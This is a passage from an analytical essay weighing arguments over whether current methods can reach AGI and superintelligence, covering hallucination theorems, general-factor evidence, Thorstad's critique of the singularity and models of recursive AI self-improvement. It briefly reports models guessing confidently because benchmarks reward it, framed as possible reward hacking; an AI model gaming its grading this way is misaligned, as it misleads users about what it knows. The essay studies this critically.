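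Some researchers argue that notes can never fill this gap. Suppose developers trained a model only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, then put a linear algebra textbook into its context window. Each concept in the book depends on earlier ones, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors before matrices. The model has a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below, and for every new token it starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights. It can write notes, but it has to make sense of those from scratch too. A student's brain, by contrast, would change over the weeks she spent learning from the book. If the argument is right, a longer context window would help a model keep track of facts but would not let it master a new field.

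The argument's weak point is its assumption that notes save no work. A clear note can record the result of a long calculation in a form the lower layers can use immediately, and models that reason at length before answering already rely on this. Reinforcement learning can also reward models for writing notes that prove useful later. That may be enough to learn how an unfamiliar company works, but it is much less clear that it would be enough for a whole new branch of mathematics.

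Developers can also change a model's weights. They can retrain the model on its own recent experience, although new training tends to damage old skills. Some researchers have trained a second network that converts a document directly into a small adjustment to a model's weights. As of late 2026, developers still mostly provide memory through notes, files and databases, which are very useful but fall well short of what the employee gains in a year.

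### Generalising beyond the training data

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, early 2026) argues that good results on individual tasks don't establish general intelligence. It cites medical studies in which models kept giving correct answers even after researchers had removed key information, but became unstable when the cases changed slightly. Correct answers are suspect when the information needed to reach them is missing, and the models had probably found shortcuts that worked on the test.

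Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the thinking that models get credit for. People choose the problem, the training data, the network's design and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts its weights. To show what he thinks the machine lacks, he uses a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and 31 dominoes must cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the task is impossible. Roitblat accepts that models can repeat this solution, which is widely available online, but thinks they could not find a comparable insight on their own.

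He also calls it a fallacy to infer from a correct answer how a machine reached it. He is right as a point of logic, but a correct answer can still be good evidence of how the machine reached it. If the question is new, the machine is unlikely to have answered from memory. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors acknowledge that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, and no model could have copied a solution that nobody had written. The online sceptic's statement that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field is therefore no longer tenable. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that models recombine existing concepts well but do not invent new ones.

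Roitblat's list of human contributions proves less than he suggests. People don't design their own brains, and most learn from textbooks and work on problems that others set them. A machine can likewise be general even if people helped to build it. Needing help with every new task would be a more serious limitation, and Roitblat gives a good example of such help. In a study that compared a model's diagnoses with those of doctors, researchers had first spent considerable time perfecting the model's instructions.

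LeCun's gap is harder to assess. Developers now train many models on images, sound and video as well as text, which partly answers his complaint about the source of the data. He would reply that the models still don't learn everyday physics from this data as a child does. But children who are born blind also grow up intelligent, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential. Some definitions of AGI also exclude motor skills.

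### Errors that persist

LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of error and no error can be corrected, an answer of 100 tokens would stay correct about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Both assumptions are too strong. A model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back, and a program can test the model's work before anyone relies on it.

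In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Several mathematical results concern whether hallucinations are unavoidable, and sceptics sometimes take them to show that language models can never be reliable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, claims that such limits guarantee some minimum rate of hallucination.

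The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalisation. It numbers the language models and the questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a refinement of the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

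This shows that for *some* set of correct answers, all the models make errors, but not that the facts of medicine or history are such a set. Errors can also be infinite in number yet very rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of 2 but only 20 among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply. The construction also works for any such list of computer programs, so it gives no reason to expect another kind of AI to do better than language models, and is no evidence for the wrong-method claim.

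A system that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid all false statements by always abstaining, so what matters is how much it can safely answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that no program that always gives a response can answer yes to every provable statement of ordinary arithmetic and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. Imamura points out that this result applies equally to neural, symbolic and hybrid systems, and that it does not indicate how often actual models err.

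Kalai and colleagues' own theorem is more informative about ordinary facts. They turn a model into a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgement − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

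The fraction compares the number of valid answers with wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. So a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will often output false ones.

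For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, if many of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, there are probably many others she has not yet seen.

The result applies to models that have only been through pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable after further training. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. That system would be far from a general intelligence, so the example shows that hallucination is avoidable but not how to make a broadly capable model reliable.

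"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated fraction *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model does better to abstain and score 0.

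Better grading may not be enough. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues don't use experiments to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by rewarded guessing. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but a model trained to guess will still guess when the search fails. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people judging news sources often withheld a firm verdict when the evidence was mixed, while language models tended to judge the same sources confidently. This overconfidence is a fault in the models tested, but the theorems give no reason to think that training can't correct it.

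### Whether the method has already changed

Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning, search and external memory have all narrowed the gaps. This progress is evidence against the claim that present methods will not reach general intelligence if "present methods" includes these techniques, but it supports the claim if the term excludes them.

If the claim is only that predicting text is not enough, developers have conceded it in practice by adding all these things. Marcus has long recommended hybrid systems that join neural networks to other components, and he can fairly say that developers have moved towards his view. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is a hybrid in a loose sense, and so is one whose proofs go through a mechanical proof checker.

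If "present methods" means everything that leading developers do in late 2026, it includes the additions, and the sceptic has to show that they too will fall short. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that he considered the company 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and expected it within a couple of years, though it would still be uneven. He was betting on one general model with many uses. Marcus replies that the mind has many parts that work in different ways.

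Either side can make its position impossible to refute by choosing what counts as a present method. A sceptic might call every successful addition to language models a new method, while a believer might call any system that contains a language model a language model. The narrow claim, that text prediction alone will not reach general intelligence, is well supported, but very little follows from it now that nobody relies on text prediction alone. The broad claim, that language models will fall short even with the additions, is still open. The best evidence for it is that the additions have helped least with lasting learning on the job and with work whose results are hard to check.

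### From the wrong method to a distant date

Even the broad version implies that AGI is far off only if we also assume that the missing ideas will take a long time to find and put to use. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts much of the sceptics' diagnosis. He thinks that firms get little value from AI outside programming because the models lack essential abilities, not because new technology always spreads slowly. Yet he expects AGI within a decade or two.

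The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), attacks the premise directly. He notes that LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning of another kind, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so neither is asking for a completely fresh start. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is

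T / (T + t)

The *transformer*, the network design behind modern language models, appeared nine years ago. This gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The rule is a crude guide. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap from 1967 to 2010, and AGI might need several new ideas. A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power now exists.

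Still, the rule shows how confident a sceptic would have to be to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. It gives about a 40% chance of a new transformer-sized advance by then. If she accepted that figure, she would have to put the chance that the advance leads to AGI in time below 1 in 400. If she thought the figure was ten times too high, the limit would still be 1 in 40. She would also have to be more than 99.9% sure that present methods won't reach AGI by then, and the gaps described above don't justify nearly that much confidence.

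Defenders of the low figure reply that no new approach is likely to go from an obscure paper to AGI in seven years. Language models have had longer than that since OpenAI's first GPT in 2018, and many people deny that they are AGI. But hardly anyone in 2018 would have believed what those models could do seven years later, and a new method would start with far more computing power and many more researchers. Roitblat says the missing discoveries are very difficult to predict. If so, that is a reason to spread one's credence over many dates or suspend judgement, rather than be confident either that AGI will come soon or that it won't.

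### What would count for and against the claim

A fair test of the claim requires defining "present methods" in advance. The definition might include any system built around a pretrained neural network, with reinforcement learning and tools, but exclude a network that learns by a fundamentally different rule.

The claim would lose much of its support if such a system joined an unfamiliar company and improved over a year as a good recruit does, without engineers retraining it for each new duty. Success in the linear algebra experiment would count even more against the claim, because those who propose the experiment firmly predict failure. Another good test would be to count how many hours of play the system needs to match an average player at a complex game released after its training ended. To test reliability, researchers could set confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% on unfamiliar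 questions and check whether the system's answers are right at least that often.

The claim would gain support if, over a long period, more computing power and training kept improving results on checkable tasks but barely improved learning on the job or work that only experts can judge. The evidence would be stronger still if a different method closed those gaps with much less data. An absurd mistake by a chatbot is weak evidence for the claim, since both sides expect uneven systems to make some. Another high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence against it, since Marcus and Chollet would expect that from a system with a large stock of skills.

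## Doubts about intelligence far beyond the human level

Someone who expects AGI soon can still be sceptical about superintelligence. The bold version of this scepticism is that AI will never greatly exceed human ability. The cautious version is that it won't do so quickly, which would leave people years or decades to adapt. Evidence that progress takes time supports only the cautious version, because the bold version would still be wrong if AI took fifty years to greatly exceed human ability.

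### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing critic of predictions of AI catastrophe, to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He instead set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), and Alexander replied with his own open letter.

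Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, and extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, and is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, can find thousands of seeds months after burying them. No unaided person could do this, but it would be odd to conclude that the bird is either cleverer than we are or simply less clever.

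Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* also criticises how the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expected AGI by 2027 if the lines on his graphs stayed straight. But school years rank the models without showing that the steps between them are equal. Similarly, the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was a second or an hour ahead, so nobody could use it to predict the next winner's time.

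This is a good objection to statements such as "a thousand times more intelligent than a human", which have no clear meaning without a unit, but it is much weaker against superintelligence as such. Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict on the exchange. Under the usual definition of superintelligence, the answer is nearly every intellectual field. If a machine did better chemistry than the best chemists, better legal work than the best lawyers, and so on through nearly all fields, nobody would need a common unit to see that it had surpassed people.

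The definition also requires the machine to be *far* better, but people can measure that one field at a time. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a difference of *d* points means that the stronger player should outscore the weaker by a ratio of

10^(d/400) to 1

Under the Elo system, a chess player rated 400 points above her opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred. The best chess programs are rated several hundred points above the best human players, so we can say they are far better at chess without having a theory of intelligence.

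Alexander thinks the matter is simple. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and if later models keep improving, they will pass people at some point. He adds that Pinker doubted at several earlier stages that the models would get much better. To answer the point about mechanisms, he uses *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof paper from 2017 that pretends to prove no machine could ever be bigger than a human. The paper argues that size is not one quantity, since a snake may be very long but only a few inches high, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. It concludes that calling machines "bigger" than people would be naive, even though a cruise ship obviously is bigger.

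The spoof shows that a comparison can be clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in close ones. If Pinker's argument is that no machine could greatly exceed us because intelligence has many dimensions, the spoof refutes it. But shipyards have already built cruise ships, and the spoof gives no reason to think that engineers can build the equivalent for intelligence. A cruise ship also exceeds a person on every dimension of size while being worse at many things a person does, such as getting through a front door. A superintelligence would have to be better at nearly all of them.

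### What a general factor can predict

Alexander's positive evidence comes from the way abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles with shapes. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, *g*. In the simplest model,

score on a test = (weight of *g* in that test × the person's *g*) + a part specific to the test

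Pinker accepts *g* in people. Alexander cites studies that report a similar factor in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that an animal's intelligence may depend simply on how many neurons it has. That explanation can't be quite right, because an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement. For AI, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training in either.

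These findings are evidence against a strong reading of Pinker's argument. A model's score in grammar is a good guide to its skill at programming, which would be unlikely if each ability needed its own mechanism and the mechanisms had little in common. Progress in one area therefore probably brings progress in many others, at least among the models that researchers have tested.

It is harder to extrapolate from such a general factor to systems that don't exist yet, because it describes how existing things differ from one another, not how far the largest of them could grow. In any town, for example, houses with more bedrooms also tend to have more floor space, bigger gardens and higher prices, and a statistician could extract a general factor of houses from the records. She could use this factor to help guess the price of a house she had not seen, but not to work out whether anyone could build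 a house with a million bedrooms, or whether its garden would be any bigger.

Whether the pattern will continue depends on what causes it. Language models' abilities probably rise together largely because developers train the better models with more computing power and text, which improves almost every ability. As long as progress comes from this source, abilities should keep rising together. But developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, which helps most with mathematics and programming. This could weaken the correlations between abilities, and a single factor would then describe new models less accurately than earlier ones.

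A general factor can also coexist with an ability that doesn't improve at all. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but still got zero for storing new long-term memories. Alexander accepts that AI is currently "spiky", much better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at its weakest skills. This follows only if those skills keep improving too, and AI's average score can rise for years while they don't.

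Still, none of this gives a reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. Alexander agrees that improvement will eventually flatten out, but he sees no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point. He is right that human ability would be a strange place for it. The size of the birth canal and the energy in our ancestors' food constrained the evolution of the human brain, and neither constrains a data centre. A sceptic who expects machines to stop at our level needs a separate explanation of why their limit should be so close to ours. One possible explanation is that models learn from human work and so can't surpass it. But reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of human success, and chess programs that learned only by playing themselves surpassed every human player.

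Pinker's other point, that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment, is true of any mind. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, the trial will take about ten years, however clever the people or machines running it. But a superintelligent machine needn't be omniscient, only far better than the best humans, who also have to observe and experiment. Observers can differ greatly in how much they learn from the same data. Johannes Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion mainly from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made, and other astronomers could have studied them for a lifetime without finding those laws. We should therefore expect slow progress in fields where experiments take years, but the need for observation gives us little reason to think superintelligence will never be built.

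### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the hypothesis that machines, after approaching the human level, will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Some supporters of the hypothesis have in mind two or three orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The philosopher David Chalmers considers the possibility of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

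Intelligence would have to grow very fast to get far beyond the human level. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, this would take 20 years. Many supporters of the idea therefore assume *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

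Rapid growth in intelligence would also have to continue for a long time, and Thorstad points out that fast growth often doesn't. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 a well-known study fitted a hyperbolic curve to the population figures and found that, if the trend continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

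His main reason for expecting AI to slow down in the same way is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Clever machines could do research faster, but good ideas would still get harder for them to find.

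He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can't speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest. Building chip factories and power stations is slow, and so is mining the materials for them. Transistors are also nearing physical limits, since their smallest parts are already only about ten atoms wide.

His remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources devoted to it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. One survey found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. Similarly, according to Notes from the Circus, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote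 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal increase in intelligence would then require multiplying the resources by the same factor, perhaps ten.

Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, which is a problem for Thorstad as well as for the people he criticises. Elo ratings are logarithmic. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio by which it should outscore a fixed opponent grows exponentially, increasing tenfold each decade. Neither is the true scale of intelligence. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps AI systems make the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

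Thorstad makes a stronger case when he criticises the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers needs to show that increases in intelligence always produce proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he helped to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been as intelligent as he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

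Bostrom's argument uses a simple formula:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires. Bostrom lists ways in which recalcitrance might be low. For example, engineers who had just copied a human brain in software could probably make the copy run faster by simplifying it, and a system that had learned from a small database could learn from a whole library. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but notes that each can be made only once.

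### How much depends on the returns to research

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let A be the ability of AI systems, with A = 1 at the start, and suppose that these systems do all the research that improves AI. Ability then grows according to

dA/dt = A^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability is growing at a given moment. The exponent r measures the returns to ability, meaning how strongly greater ability speeds up further progress. When r = 1, the solution is A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other r it is

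A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

| r | A at time 1 | A at time 5 | A at time 10 | Time at which A reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | infinite | none | 3.7 |

At time 10, ability is 36 times its starting level with r = 0.5 and about 22,000 times with r = 1. With r = 1.2, it becomes infinite at time 5. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point when r is above 1, and Thorstad's physical limits explain why. The equation doesn't determine whether that happens after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one.

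Suppose that whenever AI ability doubles, the amount of research done each year also doubles, but the next doubling of ability requires k times as much research as the last. Then the exponent r is 2 − log₂ k. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and all the later ones together take less than three years. If k is 3, each takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about 38 years.

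Thorstad's observation that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether growth will slow down. Ideas get harder to find whenever k is above 1, but growth slows only if k is above 2. In his own example of chips, the research needed rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling required only about 14% more research than the last. If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research done, progress would have sped up greatly despite the falling productivity. Thorstad is right to warn that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but growth in the number and skill of AI researchers would compound as well.

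The calculation shows that whether an explosion happens depends on k, which nobody knows well, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Twice as many transistors may not mean twice as much useful research, particularly if experiments have to wait for new chips. The 14% figure is for chips, and k could be much higher for the algorithms behind AI. With k at 2, growth is exponential, but with k at 1.74, r is 1.2 and the curve diverges at time 5. Early measurements would hardly distinguish the two cases. At time 1, ability has grown 2.7-fold in the first and 3.1-fold in the second, and any real measure of AI ability is far too rough to detect the difference.

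### Whether AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The model assumes that AI systems do all the research, which was not true in 2026. In September of that year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how far Claude had automated the company's AI research. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. The 26% is a rough figure because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite the increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

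Sceptics may take the missing doubling as evidence against an explosion, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks suggests that everyone should have expected it. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − p)

For p = 0.26, this is about 1.35. Research would go twice as fast only if p reached 50%, and ten times as fast only if it reached 90%. The calculation treats the index as a share of working time and leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead. Even so, it suggests that the finding would be about equally likely whether or not an explosion will follow. The finding should therefore barely change anyone's credence in a future explosion, though it is evidence that one was not already well under way in the summer of 2026.

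The same formula shows that research could speed up greatly despite a bottleneck. If people had to do the last tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could still run ten times as fast, and a decade of progress would take a year. Whether this would be enough for superintelligence depends on how much progress is needed, which the formula doesn't include.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative, because it shows how quickly a company can hand over research once its models are good enough. Thorstad's view will gain a lot of support if the share keeps climbing but progress doesn't speed up, while his bottlenecks will look less serious if progress speeds up roughly as the formula allows. Researchers would have to account for developers spending far more on chips and staff every year, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. The clearest sign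 of feedback would be faster progress with the same computing power and number of people.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations as separate stages, each with its own pace. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for almost forty years, because the big benefits required redesigning buildings and working methods around the motors.

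Slow adoption mostly limits the effects of AI, not its ability. If hospitals took twenty years to trust a superhuman diagnostic system, patients would benefit slowly, but the system would still be superhuman. Slow adoption can also hold back ability, because developers learn from how customers use a product and fund research with what those customers pay. A system meant to run a hospital probably can't become good at it without working in hospitals. But for AI to be used in AI research, only the companies that make it need to adopt it. Anthropic, for example, didn't need anyone else's permission to let Claude lead a quarter of its research.

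Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better technology and institutions. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar point about individuals. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain gained enormously from having many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One reader replied that this is not very reassuring, because a single AI can copy itself and share its memories, so it is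 already a collective.

Whoever is right about that, the argument concerns what a superintelligence could do to the world. Trevithick's poverty didn't make him a worse engineer, and a machine without money or legal rights could still be far better than people in nearly every intellectual field. Someone can therefore expect AI's effects to be slow and manageable without denying that superintelligence is possible, and slow effects aren't evidence that it is impossible.

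Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that few real tasks leave much room to outperform trained people with good tools. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the result depends on chance. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at.

Some tasks do leave little or no room for performance far beyond the human level. In noughts and crosses, no intelligence can beat a child who has learned to play perfectly. Forecasting can be similar. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and nobody could find out anything more. A forecaster who says 60% can expect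 a score of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect 0.21, an improvement of only 0.01. If closer study of the evidence could show that the candidate's chance was really 95%, the perfect forecaster's expected score would fall to about 0.05. The room for improvement therefore depends on how much more a better mind could learn from the available evidence.

How many fields are like elections is therefore an empirical question. Mathematics seems very different, since a proof involves no luck and some problems have gone unsolved for a century or more. Alexander mentions OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model has solved one of the most famous, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Engineering probably has plenty of room for improvement too, since few existing machines come close to what the laws of physics allow. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right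 about politics and business but wrong about science, AI might never surpass people in enough fields to count as superintelligent, but it could still be as far ahead of the best scientists as chess programs are ahead of the best players.

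## The case that doubt is no longer justified

People who think scepticism about AGI is no longer justified rely mainly on four arguments. The first is that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist. The second is that nothing we know of would stop AI's progress just below human level. The third is that AI's measured ability has risen for years and will probably keep rising. The fourth is that, by a fair standard, AGI is already here. These arguments answer different doubts, so someone who accepts that the brain proves AGI is possible can still consistently expect it to take a century.

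### The brain as an existence proof

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The human brain likewise shows that a physical object can be generally intelligent, so no law of physics forbids it. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Anyone who thinks an artefact could never be generally intelligent must explain what a brain has that no artefact could have.

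In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from three premises that human-level AI will be built. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws. The second is that people will one day be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. The third is that such an emulation would be a human-level AI. Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI unless a disaster intervenes or people decide not to build it. He judges intelligence by behaviour here, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the emulation would be conscious.

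A sceptic can reject the argument from the brain by holding that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for the sceptic's much stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith, who count the argument from the brain as one of the two main objections to their position, accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone could obtain the models needed to reproduce what it does. The argument therefore refutes the claim that AGI is impossible in principle, but not the claim that it is impossible in practice.

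The argument also gives no date. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The argument doesn't support superintelligence either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

### What evolution adds

One argument against the view that AGI is impossible in practice is that evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without foresight or a mathematical model of the mind. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to do at least as well.

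One way to do so would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what this would take. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵, including about 10²⁴ in insects. A very simple model of one neuron needs about 1,000 calculations a second. Squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year of computing would then require

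10²⁵ neurons × 10³ calculations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate evolution range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model is. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by 5 powers of ten or 25.

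A looser version of the argument avoids these sums. If blind trial and error found intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some route. But this assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The beings on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from her interviews. If this is right, our own existence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

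Philosophers disagree about whether it is right. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as if she were a random member of the group of observers she belongs to. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and one of these people knows only this. Under self-sampling alone, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she also accepts self-indication, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people.

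Self-indication favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that its odds of evolving are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No discovery in biology could outweigh that. A rule that settles a question about the history of life without empirical evidence needs far better support than this one has, so it is safer to look for evidence unaffected by the selection effect.

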